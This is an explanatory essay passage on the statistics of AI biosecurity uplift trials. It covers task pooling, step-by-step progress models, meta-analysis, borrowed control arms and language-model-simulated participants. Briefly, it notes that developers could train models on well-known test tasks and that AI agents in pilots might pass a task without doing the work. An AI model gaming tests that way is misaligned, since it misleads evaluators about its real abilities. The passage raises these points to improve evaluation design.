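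Pooling also requires a choice of scale. A simple weighted average of the trial's five published risk ratios is only about 1.1, because pipetting gets nearly two thirds of the weight. About 78% of the internet arm succeeded at pipetting, so that task's risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.3 however good the AI was. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, and the same average calculated with them is about 1.4. The model uses odds, which seems right when some tasks are easy and others are hard.

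### What choosing the model afterwards costs

After seeing a disappointing primary result, researchers can pool tasks, drop a task, or change the scale or the prior, and each choice gives a different answer. The 5% false-positive rate applies to a test fixed in advance. Nobody can calculate the equivalent rate for an analysis the researchers might not have run if the first result had been different.

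Hong and colleagues limited this problem by labelling the analysis as post hoc, publishing their code and fitting four versions of the model. The versions broadly agreed on the pooled effect, though they differed on individual tasks. This agreement makes a deliberately favourable choice unlikely, but it can't show that a new trial would give the same answer, because all four versions used the same data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research on social and behavioural science in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to its numbers. When other researchers repeated studies with new participants, the effects were typically less than half as large.

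Researchers can avoid the problem in the next trial by including the pooled model in the analysis plan. The table shows estimates of what that would achieve with tasks like Active Site's, assuming a 6.6% base rate for the core tasks and a one-sided 5% test. The figures for the pooled model are based on the width of the published interval and are probably optimistic, because they treat all of the interval's precision as coming from the data when some of it came from the prior.

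| True risk ratio | Power with 153 people, core tasks only | Power with 153 people, pooled model | Total people for 80% power, core tasks only | Total people for 80% power, pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 72% | 500 | 190 |
| 1.4 | 15% | 28% | 2,580 | 800 |

With pooling, a trial slightly larger than the Active Site trial could detect a doubling. Detecting a ratio of 1.4 would still take about 800 people, far fewer than 2,580 but about five times as many as took part in the Active Site trial.

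### Does progress predict success?

Hong and colleagues also pooled across steps. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in total and recorded how far each person got. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final step of assembling DNA.

For each task, they then fitted a model that estimates a single odds ratio for getting further, assumed to be the same at every step. The model uses information from people who never finish, which a pass-or-fail outcome discards. The probability that AI helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

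A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to last, and the same people did all the tasks. The chance of getting such a lopsided result from independent coin flips, about five in a million, therefore doesn't apply here. The probabilities from the statistical model are a better guide. With a weak prior, 81% is roughly equivalent to a one-sided p-value of 0.19, and 96% to one of 0.04.

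Some of the steps also measure initiative more than skill, such as reporting that you have started or requesting any materials, whether or not they are correct. In the DNA task, participants in the AI arm sent their first requests sooner but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as those in the internet arm. A chatbot that gives people the confidence to begin could put the AI arm ahead at many early steps without making anyone more skilled.

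In the DNA task, the AI arm was ahead at the preregistered milestone, a partly correct product, but not at the end. In the AI arm, 22 people reached the milestone and 12 of them finished the task. In the internet arm, 18 reached it and 14 of them finished. The difference in completion rates after the milestone could easily be chance (p = 0.19), but it is also consistent with AI helping people reach the hard part and then giving them bad advice.

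The choice of steps also matters. Ten people in each arm reached the preregistered milestone for producing the virus, but the AI arm was ahead at the easier threshold used in the step-by-step analysis. The milestone wasn't necessary for success, since 14 people in the AI arm produced the virus and only ten of the arm's participants had reached the milestone.

Within one trial, people who get further are more likely to finish, but testers need to know whether a tool that increases progress also increases success. They can learn that only from several trials or arms that measure both. Until then, a step-by-step analysis is useful for finding where people get stuck and for deciding whether a longer trial might show an effect, but it is weak evidence that AI enables people to complete the whole task.

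### Planned meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies. The partial pooling formula applies again, with $t$ now the true spread of uplift between studies. For $K$ studies of equal size, the average uplift has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{t^2+s^2}{K}}$$

Suppose several laboratories each run a two-arm trial with 30 people per arm, AI adds an average of 10.8 percentage points to an 18.8% base rate, and the true effect varies between laboratories by 5 points. One such trial has about 25% power. Pooling five trials raises power to about 64%, and pooling ten, with 600 people in total, raises it to about 88%.

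One trial of 300 people would be better than five trials of 60 for estimating the effect in a single laboratory, with a standard error of 4.9 points. But the five trials would estimate the average effect across laboratories more precisely, with a standard error of 5.4 points instead of 7.0, because a single laboratory might be unusual. This calculation ignores fixed costs, which make five laboratory trials much more expensive than one. It also assumes that researchers know $t$, and five studies provide little more information about it than four arms do.

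Published uplift studies are too different to combine into a single estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study gave an odds ratio of about 4, while the Active Site tasks averaged about 1.4. The midpoint on the log scale is about 2.4, which describes neither kind of task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure separately, and reporting separate results for different kinds of user. Researchers could sensibly pool results within these groups.

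In a planned meta-analysis, researchers agree on the tasks, outcomes and analysis before any of the studies report. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed shared libraries of tasks that a consortium could pay for together, and one of them expected "huge economies of scale". They also wanted common conventions for control arms, such as a standard set of tools for everyone without AI. If laboratories publish only clear effects, the pooled estimate will be precise but biased. Planning in advance would help with this publication bias, provided that the consortium's members commit to including every result.

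Paskov and colleagues point out that with shared tasks, researchers may settle on what is easy to measure instead of what matters. If every laboratory uses the same unrealistic task, the meta-analysis will be precise but provide little evidence about real misuse. Developers could also end up training models on well-known tasks, so a task library would need to keep some tasks private and replace them from time to time.

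### Borrowing earlier controls

Pooling across studies can also mean reusing an earlier study's control arm. Active Site has already observed 76 people attempting its tasks with only the internet, and the next trial might use their results in place of some new controls.

One method is a discounted prior, which statisticians call a power prior. Researchers choose a discount $a$ between 0 and 1 and count each earlier control as a fraction $a$ of a person. With a discount of 0.5, Active Site's 76 controls and five successes count as 38 people and 2.5 successes. The right discount depends on how much success rates change between studies. If the typical change is $d$ and the base rate is $p$, then $n_0$ earlier controls are worth about

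$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p)/n_0 + d^2}$$

new ones. With an 18.8% base rate, 76 earlier controls are worth about 63 new ones if rates typically change by 2 points, 34 if they change by 5, and 13 if they change by 10. Even a million earlier controls would be worth only 15 new ones at a 10-point change, because having more of them can't show what people would do today.

In the study with 30 people in each of five arms, 34 extra controls would raise the power for each tool modestly, from 60% to about 68%. Researchers also have to guess the typical change between control arms, because two studies provide only one observed difference. Some methods set the discount automatically based on whether the old and new controls agree, but 30 new controls are too few to detect a change of several points.

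Changes in users and in ordinary technology between studies limit both meta-analysis and borrowed controls. If both arms improve from one study to the next, uplift can stay the same while people's total ability rises. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Studies should therefore report the success rate in every arm as well as the uplift.

Borrowed controls are most useful when two studies run close together in time, in the same laboratory, with the same recruitment and internet filter. For a study run a year later, a few dozen new controls are worth the money.

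### Automated tests and simulated participants

Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, which almost eliminates sampling error in measuring what a model can do alone. But using them to estimate uplift introduces a different error, the gap between what a model can do and what a novice gets out of it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) credits automated tests with reproducibility and breadth, but notes that they poorly represent the back-and-forth of real misuse. The Active Site researchers chose models that scored well on biology benchmarks and still found at most modest uplift. About 40% of people in the AI arm never uploaded an image to the chatbots, and people who used the models more were not clearly more successful.

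Benchmark scores can still improve a study with several arms. Testers can use them to choose which tools to test. In the analysis, testers can also pull each tool's estimate towards the value its benchmark score predicts instead of towards the overall average. This helps only if benchmark scores predict uplift, and four arms are too few to check whether they do.

A more ambitious idea is to use language models to simulate participants. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish between replacing real participants with simulated ones and using real participants to correct the simulation.

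Substituting simulated participants for human ones looks dangerous for uplift studies. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in humans. Simulated effects tend to be too large, and simulated people vary less than real ones, which makes standard errors too small. A model simulating a novice may also use knowledge of biology that a real novice lacks, which would distort the base rate.

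Accurate prediction does not guarantee an accurate estimate of uplift. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues describe, labels that were 90% accurate produced a bias of about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to the variable under study. If simulated novices ask a chatbot better questions than real novices do, that error occurs only in the AI arm and is counted as uplift.

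Simulating more people doesn't fix this. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, argues that a well-calibrated model can replace many human experiments that estimate averages. But it includes a bias term that stays the same however much data the model has. If simulations of uplift are typically wrong by 10 points, even an unlimited number of simulated people is only as informative as about 39 real people per arm. Yang also excludes safety-critical uses and new kinds of experiment with no close equivalent in the training data, and a misuse study is likely to be both.

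Statistical correction is safer. Researchers simulate a large group, run the real study on a smaller one, and use the people who have both a real and a simulated result to measure the error:

$$\text{corrected average} = \text{average simulated result} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated)}$$

Researchers make this correction separately for each arm. If the real participants are a random sample of the population of interest, the correction removes the bias on average, even if the simulation is poor. A better simulation lets the study use fewer participants. At best, the number needed falls by a share $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between simulated and real results within an arm. The same formula applies to a baseline test.

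For laboratory work, that correlation is likely to be low. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience hardly predicted who would succeed at growing cells. The best predictor was a test of nonverbal reasoning, but its correlation with success was only about 0.3, so adjusting for it would reduce the number of participants needed by roughly 10%. A simulation based only on a person's background is unlikely to do much better. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a way to check, by calculating how much human data an ordinary algorithm would need to predict people as well as a language model does. But that calculation requires human data from the same kind of task.

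Simulated participants are more useful before a study begins. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that AI agents could take part in pilots, where they might expose confusing instructions or ways to pass a task without doing the work. For a computer-based task, this could keep a badly designed test from reaching a human pilot group. Planners can't use simulated participants to predict how many human novices will succeed without AI.
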